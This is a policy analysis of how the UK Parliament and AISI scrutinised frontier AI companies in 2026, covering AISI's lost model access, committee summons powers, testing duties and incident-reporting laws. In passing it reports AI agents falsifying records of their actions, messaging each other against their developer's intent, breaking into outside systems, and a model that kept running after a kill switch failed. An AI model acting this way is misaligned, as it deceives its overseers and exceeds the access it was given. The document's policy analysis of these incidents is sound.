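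An unnamed British government source said national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer see the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story that revealed the omission. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but had no confirmation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a wider fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

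The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. This meant that AISI's access now differed between American companies, and nobody had publicly explained why.

Byrne was losing patience with AISI in the same few days because it was slow to arrange a meeting with the committee. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote in his letter of 7 September, which he copied to Narayan.

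Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, replied to the committee later in September, when it was already public knowledge that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged this and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted his claim that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

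In July Narayan said that AISI tested all the core frontier models from the three companies. In September AISI's director, De Zoete, was more careful and said only that it tested some of the most capable ones.

### The request from the White House

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

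In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Byrne sent his letters to the companies on the same day. Andy Burnham was in New York for the UN General Assembly, where he met Donald Trump and promoted AISI as a leader in international AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

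Byrne could have been reacting to the omission of Mythos 5.1, which the Liberal Democrat leader had raised in the Commons on 9 September. Politico's story appeared two days after Byrne's letters, too late to have prompted them.

The evidence for the two episodes differs in quality, and for Mythos 5.1 it is on the record. In its announcement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and de Zoete confirmed that AISI had not had it. Anthropic also wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access as quickly as possible. The US government therefore probably had a say in who got the model, though Anthropic did not say in the announcement that the government had asked it to exclude AISI.

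The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. Politico cited the senior US official and one person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment, Stan reported, and the White House did not respond to questions from Politico or Bloomberg. The British government said that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies, which does not contradict the report.

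The report is probably right, since officials of both governments gave the same account and the British government did not deny it. But it leaves open whether AISI missed the models of 22 September, because Politico reported what the White House had asked for, not what the companies had done in each case. It also leaves open how long an American review takes. The request concerned the order of testing, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release even though the US official said the policy covered every new frontier model. A quick American review would delay AISI by a few days, but one that ended just before launch would leave it no time to get problems fixed before customers had the model.

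On 12 October, the day before the committee's hearing, Narayan said that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Gemini 4 Argon. After his conversations with the Americans, he was "very confident" that this would continue, but he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

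The one model he named is made by Google, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement showed that AISI was still testing new American models. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September, or whether Washington had dropped its demand to go first.

### Would a law have helped?

The voluntary system had some successes, partly because of AISI's staff. AISI examined the first version of Mythos in days, in enough detail to be useful to British businesses, and the government's technology secretary said that spring that many other countries wanted to learn from it. Farrell described how the government had let AISI pay technical experts double the usual civil service salary, by counting the cost as investment in research, and had sped up its hiring. Companies could benefit from letting these experts examine a model, and an inspector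 with a legal right of entry but no expertise would have found out much less.

Farrell still thought Britain's response to Mythos lacked a crucial element, the power to enforce anything. He argued for combining AISI's expertise and speed with the European Union's regulatory powers. The EU had its own experts, but it offered them yearly contracts with a six-year limit, and it had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser to its AI Office since advertising it in late 2024.

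How much a law would have changed in September depends on the model. If Parliament had required AISI testing before a frontier model's release in Britain, Anthropic would have complied without submitting Mythos 5.1, because it was not offering the model to anyone in Britain. AISI would still not have seen it, and British officials would have had the same reason to worry about what a model with weaker safeguards could do in the wrong hands.

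The models of 22 September were ordinary commercial products, so a law could have affected them. It would have forced the companies to choose between postponing their British launch and defying the White House. Ministers would have had leverage in Washington, since American companies would have lost sales for as long as the US review held up the British one. The delay would also have harmed British businesses, which might have waited weeks for tools that their foreign competitors were already using. Ministers were trying to persuade those businesses to adopt AI faster, which probably explains some of their reluctance to legislate.

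A voluntary system also gives the tester a reason to soften its criticism. On 4 August AISI published a report, embarrassing to Anthropic, on what Claude Mythos 5 did on the live internet. Four weeks later Anthropic released the next Mythos without AISI's involvement. American policy explains this much better than revenge does, because Anthropic's restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States. But AISI depends on being invited back, and its staff must know that a harsh report could make the next invitation less likely.

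A legal duty to test models before release would probably have made it harder to keep the loss of access quiet. Anthropic's announcement said that only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, but a newspaper had to establish that AISI was among those left out. Ministers could then answer questions about the lost access by talking about GPT-6 Astra. Under such a duty, a company that launched an untested model in Britain would have broken the law, and ministers would have had to say how they would respond.

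## Could the committee have forced the companies to come?

The committee could have ordered people in Britain to attend, but it had no practical way to punish anyone who refused. It does not seem to have ordered anyone, although the press reported a summons. Byrne asked the companies to confirm whether they would send someone, which he is unlikely to have done if he had ordered them to, and LBC used both "invited" and "summoned" for the same letters.

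Declining an invitation does not break Parliament's rules, but a witness who defies an order to attend may be in contempt of Parliament, which is more serious, at least formally.

### From invitation to contempt

The House of Commons delegates its power to give orders to its committees. Standing Order No. 152 lets the committees that follow government departments "send for persons, papers and records". *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, calls the power to send for persons "unqualified", as the Conservative MP Eric Forth reminded the Speaker (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 January 2002 vol 379 cc445-6*). However, according to White's *In contempt?*, committees can compel witnesses within the UK, except members of either House and the Crown, which includes ministers.

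Committees rarely issue a summons. John Benger, then the most senior official of the Commons, told a hearing on this subject that committees had issued one summons between 1992 and 2007 and 11 or 12 since (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence*, 2019). They heard about 3,000 witnesses in a typical parliamentary session.

If a witness will not come, MPs can escalate. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, went through the whole procedure in 2018 and 2019:

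1. **Invitation.** The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited him in March 2018 to give evidence to its inquiry into "fake news". He declined.
2. **Order to attend.** The committee used its formal power and ordered him to come. He refused.
3. **Report to the House.** The committee asked the whole House of Commons for support, and on 7 June the House itself ordered him to attend. The committee's chair told MPs that this was believed to be the first such motion since 1920, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th June 2018* (2018). Cummings had until 20 June and did not comply.
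4. **Referral to the Committee of Privileges.** The House sent the case to this committee of MPs, which investigates alleged contempts. It reported in March 2019 that he had committed one.
5. **Punishment.** On 2 April 2019 the House voted to admonish him, which means that it formally told him off.

White quotes *Erskine May*, which defines a contempt as "any act or omission which obstructs or impedes either House of Parliament" in its work. No Act of Parliament defines contempt, so each House decides for itself what counts.

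Cummings had dared the committee to carry out its threats, which he correctly called empty. Evans, a former senior Commons official, noted in *Will they come when you do call for them?* (2021) that Cummings became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser less than four months after his admonishment. Evans thought the case had broken the illusion of power on which the system relied.

Byrne took only the first step. If a company had refused on 29 September, he would have had two weeks to complete the remaining steps before the hearing, whereas Cummings had resisted for a year.

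### What Parliament can still do to a witness

In theory, the Commons can fine or imprison people for contempt. According to White, it last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. Mark Hutton, a co-editor of *Erskine May* who gave evidence alongside Benger, said the courts had doubted the power to fine as early as the mid-18th century. Imprisonment would probably breach modern human rights law, depending on how the House did it. Hutton also doubted the police would carry out an arrest warrant from the Speaker, because they work within ordinary law and would not think they had the authority.

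Benger wanted Parliament to be more honest about this. He found it misleading to have an official serve a summons when the real threat to anyone who stayed away was "we will publish a criticism of you".

Yet nearly everyone who receives an order attends. Hutton put this down to the pressure on people with a public position, who want to seem fit and proper and not to defy an elected Parliament. Cummings was unusual in having little to lose. Large companies have much more to lose, and committees have had more success in getting the people who run them to attend.

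Rupert and James Murdoch, whose newspapers were caught up in the phone-hacking scandal, agreed to appear in 2011 only after a formal summons. The summons may not have been decisive, because the Labour MP Chris Bryant, a former member of the committee, said at the 2019 hearing that Rupert Murdoch came only once the scandal was already huge and he had closed the *News of the World*. The committee later concluded that other witnesses from Murdoch's company had lied to it in an earlier inquiry. In 2016, more than four years after the committee reported this, the Committee of Privileges upheld the charge against two of them, and the House admonished them.

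Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, refused an invitation in 2016 to discuss how his company treated its workers. The Business, Innovation and Skills Committee, a forerunner of Byrne's, then ordered him to attend on 7 June. In its letter, the committee wrote of seeking the House's support over any contempt, which in practice meant reporting him and asking for an order like the one Cummings later ignored, according to Fieldfisher's *Declining a select committee invitation*. Ashley first suggested he would stay away. White wrote at the time that the committee hoped the effect on the company's share price would change his mind, and Ashley did eventually give in.

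In 2018 the committee that was pursuing Cummings also wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), but he never came and the company sent other people. The Conservative MP Sir Bernard Jenkin told the 2019 hearing that he could not see how to solve this problem, particularly with American citizens, because it is extremely difficult to extradite anyone from the United States for a political purpose.

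These cases suggest that a formal order can increase the pressure on someone who already cares what the public or investors think. An order achieved nothing against Cummings, and Zuckerberg could avoid one by staying abroad.

### The reform that nobody enacted

The Commons asked the Committee of Privileges to examine these powers in 2016. Evans sets out the three options the committee had by 2021: leave the powers mysterious and unenforceable, reassert the old right to punish people, or pass a law. The committee thought the first would amount to giving up and the second would look like an empty gesture, so it chose a law.

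UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022) describes the final proposal. The Speaker would issue the summons, and anyone who disobeyed it without a reasonable excuse would commit a crime. A court could impose a fine or up to six months in prison, down from two years in the first draft. A witness who attended but answered badly would not commit the offence.

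The main objection was that the courts might end up judging Parliament's conduct. Article IX of the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops them from doing so, and Parliament is anxious to keep it that way. But judges asked to convict someone of ignoring a committee would want to know whether the committee had behaved fairly, and a jury might have to decide whether its reasons for calling the witness were good enough. Evans thought the risk manageable. He pointed out that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had similar powers and had not used them to summon people excessively.

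MPs also disagreed about whether committees should pursue companies at all. Bryant, who chaired the later stages of the inquiry, said his constituents would expect him to be able to question anyone running a major corporation. Jenkin supported the bill but took a narrower view of its use. He told the Commons that the job of committees was "not to regulate the private sector", though they might sometimes need to look at private bodies to scrutinise the government, according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Committee of Privileges* (2022). Byrne's hearing fits either view, because he wanted to question the companies and to show that British policy was inadequate.

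Jenkin suspected even then that the government would struggle to find parliamentary time for the bill. Ministers published a response in October 2022, but neither the Conservatives nor Labour took the proposals forward, according to Jones and Ludlam's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. The committee that wrote to the AI companies in September 2026 therefore had the same powers that had failed against Cummings.

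### Who was out of reach

Even the proposed law would have given Byrne little power over witnesses who stayed abroad, and most of the people who decide what the four companies build work in the United States. Public inquiries already have statutory powers, but they face the same difficulty. Jones and Ludlam describe how the inquiry into the Post Office scandal gave up on questioning Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, in 2024 because she lived in Australia and the inquiry's chairman had no adequate means of compelling her to come.

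A company that accepts an invitation can usually choose who represents it. A committee may ask for a particular executive and complain if someone else comes. It can order a named person to attend if that person is in Britain, but Byrne had left the choice to the companies. That suited them, since policy staff are used to politicians, but it meant that MPs would put technical questions to people who did not train or test the models.

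Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith in place of Pip White, to whom Byrne had written. The committee could not have ordered him to attend because he is a member of the House of Lords, though it could presumably have ordered White to attend if she was in the country.

The two Houses are independent of each other, and neither can give orders to the other's members. When a Commons committee asks a peer to attend, the Lords' standing order allows the peer to do so "if the Lord thinks fit", according to UK Parliament's *Lords’ attendance at Commons select committees* (2025). A government minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 March 2004 vol 659 c29WA* (2004) that a peer is free to decide whether to accept.

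The rule applies to peers whatever their job. Jenkin recalled that a BBC chairman had been reluctant to appear before a committee because he was a peer. Lord Booth-Smith could have relied on the same rule while working for a company that sells AI models. The proposed law would not have changed this, because the Committee of Privileges had kept its plans "deliberately minimalist" and had not sought a power to summon ministers or peers, according to a UK Parliament transcript from 2021.

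Lord Booth-Smith attended, so none of this mattered. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported his answers and the other companies'. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked him for his immunity, and as its head of policy for the region he was an obvious person to send. His immunity did not extend to the company, so if he had refused, MPs could have ordered another Anthropic employee in Britain to attend, though that order would have had the same weaknesses as any other.

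The committee did not have much more power over AISI. White explains that, in the government's view, civil servants appear before committees on behalf of ministers and under their instructions, so ministers decide who attends. Parliament has never endorsed this view. Byrne could protest about AISI's delays, but a determined minister could have prolonged them.

### What protects a witness who talks

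Unlike the companies, former employees wanted to speak, but people who leave AI companies may have signed agreements to keep secrets or not to criticise their old employer. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the committee's November report described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

Under Article IX, parliamentary privilege prevents a company from suing a witness in a British court for what he tells a select committee, whether for defamation or for breaking a confidentiality agreement. This protection does not apply if he repeats his evidence to a journalist outside the hearing.

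The protection also comes from British law, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies and many of their former staff signed American contracts. An American court might respect a foreign parliament's privileges, but the Bill of Rights of 1689 does not oblige it to.

A company can also punish someone without going to court, for example by shutting a former employee out of a share sale. Evans writes that disadvantaging a witness because of their evidence is a contempt of Parliament, and that the House has found people guilty of it. But the sanctions for anyone who is not a member of either House are unclear, and an admonishment from the Commons would probably not deter a company that had already decided to retaliate. An 1892 law is also supposed to protect witnesses, but Evans says nobody has ever invoked it.

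A formal order might have been more useful to nervous former employees than to the committee, because those who had signed confidentiality agreements could at least have told their old employers that Parliament required them to attend.

Privilege can also help witnesses who mislead MPs. Lying to a committee is a contempt. If the witness is under oath, it is also perjury, but committees seldom use the oath, and Evans says nobody has ever been charged with perjury for lying to one. Evans thought a prosecution would be almost impossible to reconcile with Article IX, because a court would have to examine what the witness had said in Parliament.

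### A subpoena in New York

New York City Council, which held its hearing eight days before the one in London, was much more willing to use threats. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wanted evidence for bills that included rewards for whistleblowers and outside checks on some AI systems. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after her office warned that they could receive subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to attend. Meta had already agreed to appear.

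SpaceX's AI unit did not respond to the council's requests and then stayed away despite its subpoena, so even a subpoena does not guarantee attendance. But Menin could ask a judge to enforce hers, while Byrne would have had to ask the House of Commons for another order.

The subpoena threat did not bring the companies' leaders to New York either. OpenAI, Meta and Google sent policy staff, as they would in London. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities and so knew more about testing first-hand than the witness the company would send to MPs. The threat probably does not explain this choice, because OpenAI and Google sent policy staff in response to it.

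Witnesses in New York spoke under oath, which gave them a stronger reason not to lie but could not make their answers informative. Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press article *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

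### Why the companies came anyway

The four companies came to Westminster without being ordered to, and there is no public sign that Byrne threatened an order. Events in New York may have helped a little, because three of the companies had just agreed, after an argument, to face politicians there. But the threat used in New York had no force in London, and Meta had agreed to appear in New York without it.

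The companies most likely attended because doing so carried little risk and refusing would have been embarrassing. Jones and Ludlam, who write for lawyers advising companies, conclude that cooperation is usually the better choice even though Parliament is "toothless". A refusal creates its own news story, whereas a polite, well-prepared appearance often gets little coverage. Refusing would have been unusually awkward for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because their leaders had spent September telling the public that AI companies needed more supervision, and Anthropic was also about to sell shares.

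Attending also gave the companies a chance to influence MPs who might soon recommend a law. A company that stayed away would leave its competitors to tell MPs what a sensible law would look like. This probably mattered especially to Meta, because it had not joined the public calls for a slowdown and had its own interests to defend.

Attending did not guarantee that a company would avoid criticism. In January 2025 a representative of the fast-fashion retailer Shein appeared voluntarily before Byrne's committee and avoided basic questions. Byrne told the witness that this had "bordered on contempt", and said at the end that MPs had been "pretty horrified". Shein received worse publicity than many companies get for refusing to attend.

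## What did the committee ask the companies to accept?

The companies had three weeks to prepare for the hearing and knew from Byrne's ten questions what MPs wanted to discuss. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published some of the questions in its public notice. These covered testing before release, the reporting of serious incidents and the danger of a "race to the bottom" in safety. Infobae named two more subjects: AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. LBC and Infobae reported the questions by subject and did not list all ten.

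On most of these subjects, the main question was whether a company would accept a legal duty. A company that agreed in front of MPs would not have been bound by its answer, but would have found it awkward to lobby against the same duty later. Ministers had no such duty ready. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

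Existing laws give a fair idea of what the committee's questions would have meant in practice, although the committee was asking about stricter testing than any of them requires. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect a year later. In Britain, financial regulators could already punish individual managers for failures in their part of a bank.

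### Testing before release

In its notice, the committee asked whether AI companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. Under such a law, a company would have to give outside testers a nearly finished model and could not release it until they had reported.

The law would also have to settle what happens if the results are bad. In the mildest version, the company publishes them and launches anyway, leaving customers and journalists to hold it to account. In the strictest, the model needs a licence, as a new medicine does. A compromise would let the launch go ahead unless a regulator objected within, say, 30 days. That would suit an industry that releases new models every few weeks, because a regulator that fell behind would not delay every release. It would also guarantee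 AISI a fixed period for its tests.

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law, and it leaves most of the testing to the companies. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do harm across the whole EU market. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, also requires independent evaluators. A company is exempt from this requirement if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

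California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must state in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully state that none were. New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law before it took effect. If the four companies had agreed to compulsory independent testing in Britain, they would therefore have accepted more than they had to anywhere else.

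In September, Elon Musk proposed a private alternative in which competing companies would test one another's models before release, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month by the London law firm Fladgate. Competitors have the skill and motive to look hard for faults, but they also have good reason to exaggerate those faults and to use the tests to study a rival's unreleased product.

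The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a statutory body that could test AI systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. Discussing the plan in *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) warned that a single regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how AI is used in, for example, healthcare or legal services. This objection is serious for systems that sort job applications or read X-rays, but weaker for frontier models, because regulating those requires knowledge of hacking, biology and model behaviour, which AISI already has.

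Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that several British regulators had told the human rights committee that a lack of resources was a greater obstacle than a lack of legal powers. But those regulators supervise the organisations that use AI, whereas for the developers of frontier models Britain had a well-funded institute and no legal powers.

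"Release" would be hard to define. Ludlam and colleagues point out that AI software never reaches the market in a final version because its makers keep updating it. A law that required new tests after every update would overwhelm AISI, but one that covered only new product names would let a company substantially change a model's safeguards after testing, as Charlie Maynard said had happened with GPT-5.5. The usual answer is to require a new test after any change that could materially increase the risk, although the company would normally be the first to judge whether a change meets that standard.

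Testing before release would also miss prototypes such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. California partly covers them by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. A British law could go further by requiring outside testing before a company runs a powerful model with hacking tools on its own computers. The committee's question about incidents covered internal use, but its question about testing before release did not.

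A duty to test early matters most where nobody can undo a release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a company withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Such an order works well when a model runs on its maker's own servers, but less well when another company hosts it, a limit that OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed out to MPs, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve almost nothing, because anyone may have copied it. To influence such a model, Britain would have to act before its release.

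### Which models would the rules cover?

A testing law needs a threshold so that AISI doesn't spend time testing low-risk chatbots. The EU and California both use the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

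As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is about six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training the same model on twice as much text would put it over that threshold but still far below California's.

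A computing threshold is practical because a company knows before it starts training whether a model will cross it. The AI Act relies on this, and gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it has crossed the threshold or knows that it will. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. Developers learn to get more out of the same amount of training, and a model can become more capable after training by spending longer on each answer. A figure written into an Act of Parliament would soon be out of date, so ministers would need the power to change it by regulation.

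A threshold based on tested ability would measure what people are worried about. Parliament could, for example, apply the rules to any model that completes one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network without help. A fair objection is that this is circular, since somebody would have to test every model to find out which ones had to be tested. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a short, inexpensive screening of every model above a modest computing threshold and a full examination only of those that do well. The EU's arrangement is somewhat similar. The Commission can designate a model below its computing threshold based on what the model can do, and a company with a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be designated.

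The committee asked about a third method, in which companies decide for themselves. Each leading developer has written its own policy on which abilities call for extra precautions. According to the Society for Computers and Law, evidence that MPs later heard showed that the companies set these thresholds at different levels and judged their own compliance. Companies know their models better than anyone else, but a company about to launch a product has an interest in finding that the product falls just short of the dangerous category. A company with a laxer policy can also overtake a stricter competitor without breaking any promise.

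California also limits its main duties to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. This partly answers the complaint that safety rules favour large firms, since it spares start-ups the cost of compliance staff they cannot afford. But it also exempts a well-financed laboratory that builds a very powerful model before it has anything to sell, which seems hard to defend if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

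Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies which lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law could be suspected of "moat digging", Fladgate reported. He was responding to Amodei's request for permission to coordinate with rivals on safety. He has a point about coordination, because companies that agree to slow down together also agree to compete less. An independent test of one company's model requires no such agreement. The cost would still be a greater burden for a small developer, but the state could pay it, as Britain already does when AISI tests a model.

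### Access to models and training data

AISI cannot test what it cannot reach, and the model it missed on 1 September had shown that a company could shut it out overnight. A duty to give access would mean little, though, unless it also specified the kind of access, because a tester can be let in to very different degrees:

- **The finished product.** Testers send the model questions as a customer would. They see how well its safeguards work on the day.
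- **The model without its safeguards.** Testers find out what it could do for someone who had got round them, or stolen it.
- **Internal records.** These include the model's logged reasoning and the company's own test results, and help to show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.
- **The trained parameters.** With these, scientists can look inside the model and run experiments that the company did not plan for.

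The committee also asked about training data. AISI could check whether the data included questions from a safety test, which would make a good score on that test weak evidence that the model was safe. It could also look for material that might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody could read all the data, so in practice the duty would have to let AISI search it. Companies would probably resist this more than any other form of access, because their choice of data is a large part of why one model is better than another, and because publishers and authors have been suing them over where it came from.

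The AI Act is much stronger here than the American state laws. It requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on and to keep technical documents ready for the Commission. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither California nor New York gives officials a comparable right to inspect a model. Without such a right, politicians can obtain little. When two Democrats in the US Congress asked OpenAI about the July break-in, the company described the shutdown system it was building but did not provide the logs, The Next Web reported.

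The companies usually object on grounds of commercial secrecy. Anthropic did so in December when it refused to give MPs the unredacted METR report, arguing that publishing the missing passages could speed up other AI developers' work. In his reply of 4 December, Byrne accepted that this might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee willing to receive it in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened his concern that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of safety.

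Byrne's distinction is familiar in regulation. Medicines regulators and bank supervisors routinely handle trade secrets and face penalties if they pass them on. A committee of MPs is less suited to holding such material than an inspectorate, because its members are politicians who often talk to journalists. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis, and this is a reason to give the right of access to officials rather than MPs.

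Theft is a harder problem than leaks. If AISI held copies of several companies' best models, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all by breaking into one building. The simplest precaution is to keep each model at its company and send the inspectors there. METR worked this way at OpenAI's offices.

Parliament would also have to decide whether AISI should have the power to demand access. AISI's staff rely on candid conversations with company scientists, who might become guarded if the same staff could recommend a fine. A separate regulator could issue the orders and leave the testing to AISI, but it would lack AISI's understanding of the models, and the two bodies would need to work well together. A separate regulator still seems safer, given how much of AISI's success has come from its staff.

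### Reporting serious incidents

The committee asked whether firms accepted mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave four examples in its notice:

- **Deceptive behaviour.** A model misleads the people running it, for instance by falsifying a record of what it has done.
- **Safeguards being circumvented.** A user or the model itself gets round a restriction.
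- **Unauthorised replication.** A model copies itself to a computer where nobody has allowed it to run.
- **Evidence that human control may be failing.** People find that they cannot reliably direct or stop a system, even if nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

These examples describe a model's behaviour, whereas most reporting laws start from the damage. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report an incident if someone has died or been injured after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The developer must also report any incident that has led to a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. Even if there has been no damage, it must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

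The committee's version would cover near misses. On 20 September, according to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. California would not require a report if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive anyone, but the committee's wording would clearly cover the incident because a failed kill switch is a plain sign of failing control. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades because accidents are too rare to learn from on their own.

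The drawback is the number of reports. Fladgate, citing Axios, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most of them were presumably trivial. Chatbot users, for example, circumvent safeguards every day. A regulator that received a separate report on each case would soon stop reading them. A sensible law would require companies to promptly report anything that reached an outside system or that they could not stop, and to summarize the rest periodically.

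Every such law also has to set when the reporting deadline starts to run, which is usually when the company learns of the incident. In June an OpenAI agent got into data held by Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by some weeks, but it would not have shortened the period before August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. To cover that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents properly, or start the deadline when a competent company would have noticed the incident. Australia's government has since accepted a review's recommendation to consider compulsory reporting.

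Britain was preparing its own reporting law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it would place the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack. Operators of essential services, data centres and certain IT companies would have to report serious cyber incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that had built the agent and lost track of it would not. In October ministers said they would explore strengthening parts of the bill against threats from AI, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to assess the bill against the evidence it heard on testing and reporting.

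### Who would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face?

The July break-in is a good test of these rules because its dates are known. The table counts from 16 July for Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack that day, and from 20 July for OpenAI, when its staff found evidence that the intruder was theirs. A strict regulator might count from 19 July for OpenAI, the date of the company's internal alarm.

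| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time allowed | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | OpenAI, to the European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August, if the incident qualifies |
| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July, had the law been in force |
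| UK data protection law | Hugging Face, to the Information Commissioner's Office | 72 hours | 19 July at the latest, if the personal data of people in Britain was at risk |
| The duty in the committee's question | The developer, to an authority not yet chosen | Not specified | None |

The European entry is the firmest, though it can be disputed. The Act itself only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and defines these by their results, such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The five-day limit comes from the code that OpenAI signed. OpenAI might also have argued that an unreleased prototype was outside the Act, which regulates models on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat everything developed from the same main training run as a single model, so that argument is difficult if the prototype shared a run with a released model,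 and much better if it came from a new one. In any case, the Commission could not have punished a late report in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's public admission.

In California the answer depends almost entirely on deception. Nobody was hurt, and no published estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion. But some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, and they exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The test they were taking was designed to measure hacking, not dishonesty, so the law's exception for deliberate provocation should not apply. OpenAI could still reply that agents trying to get a high test score had not shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A court might accept that argument, though it would seem inconsistent with OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot".

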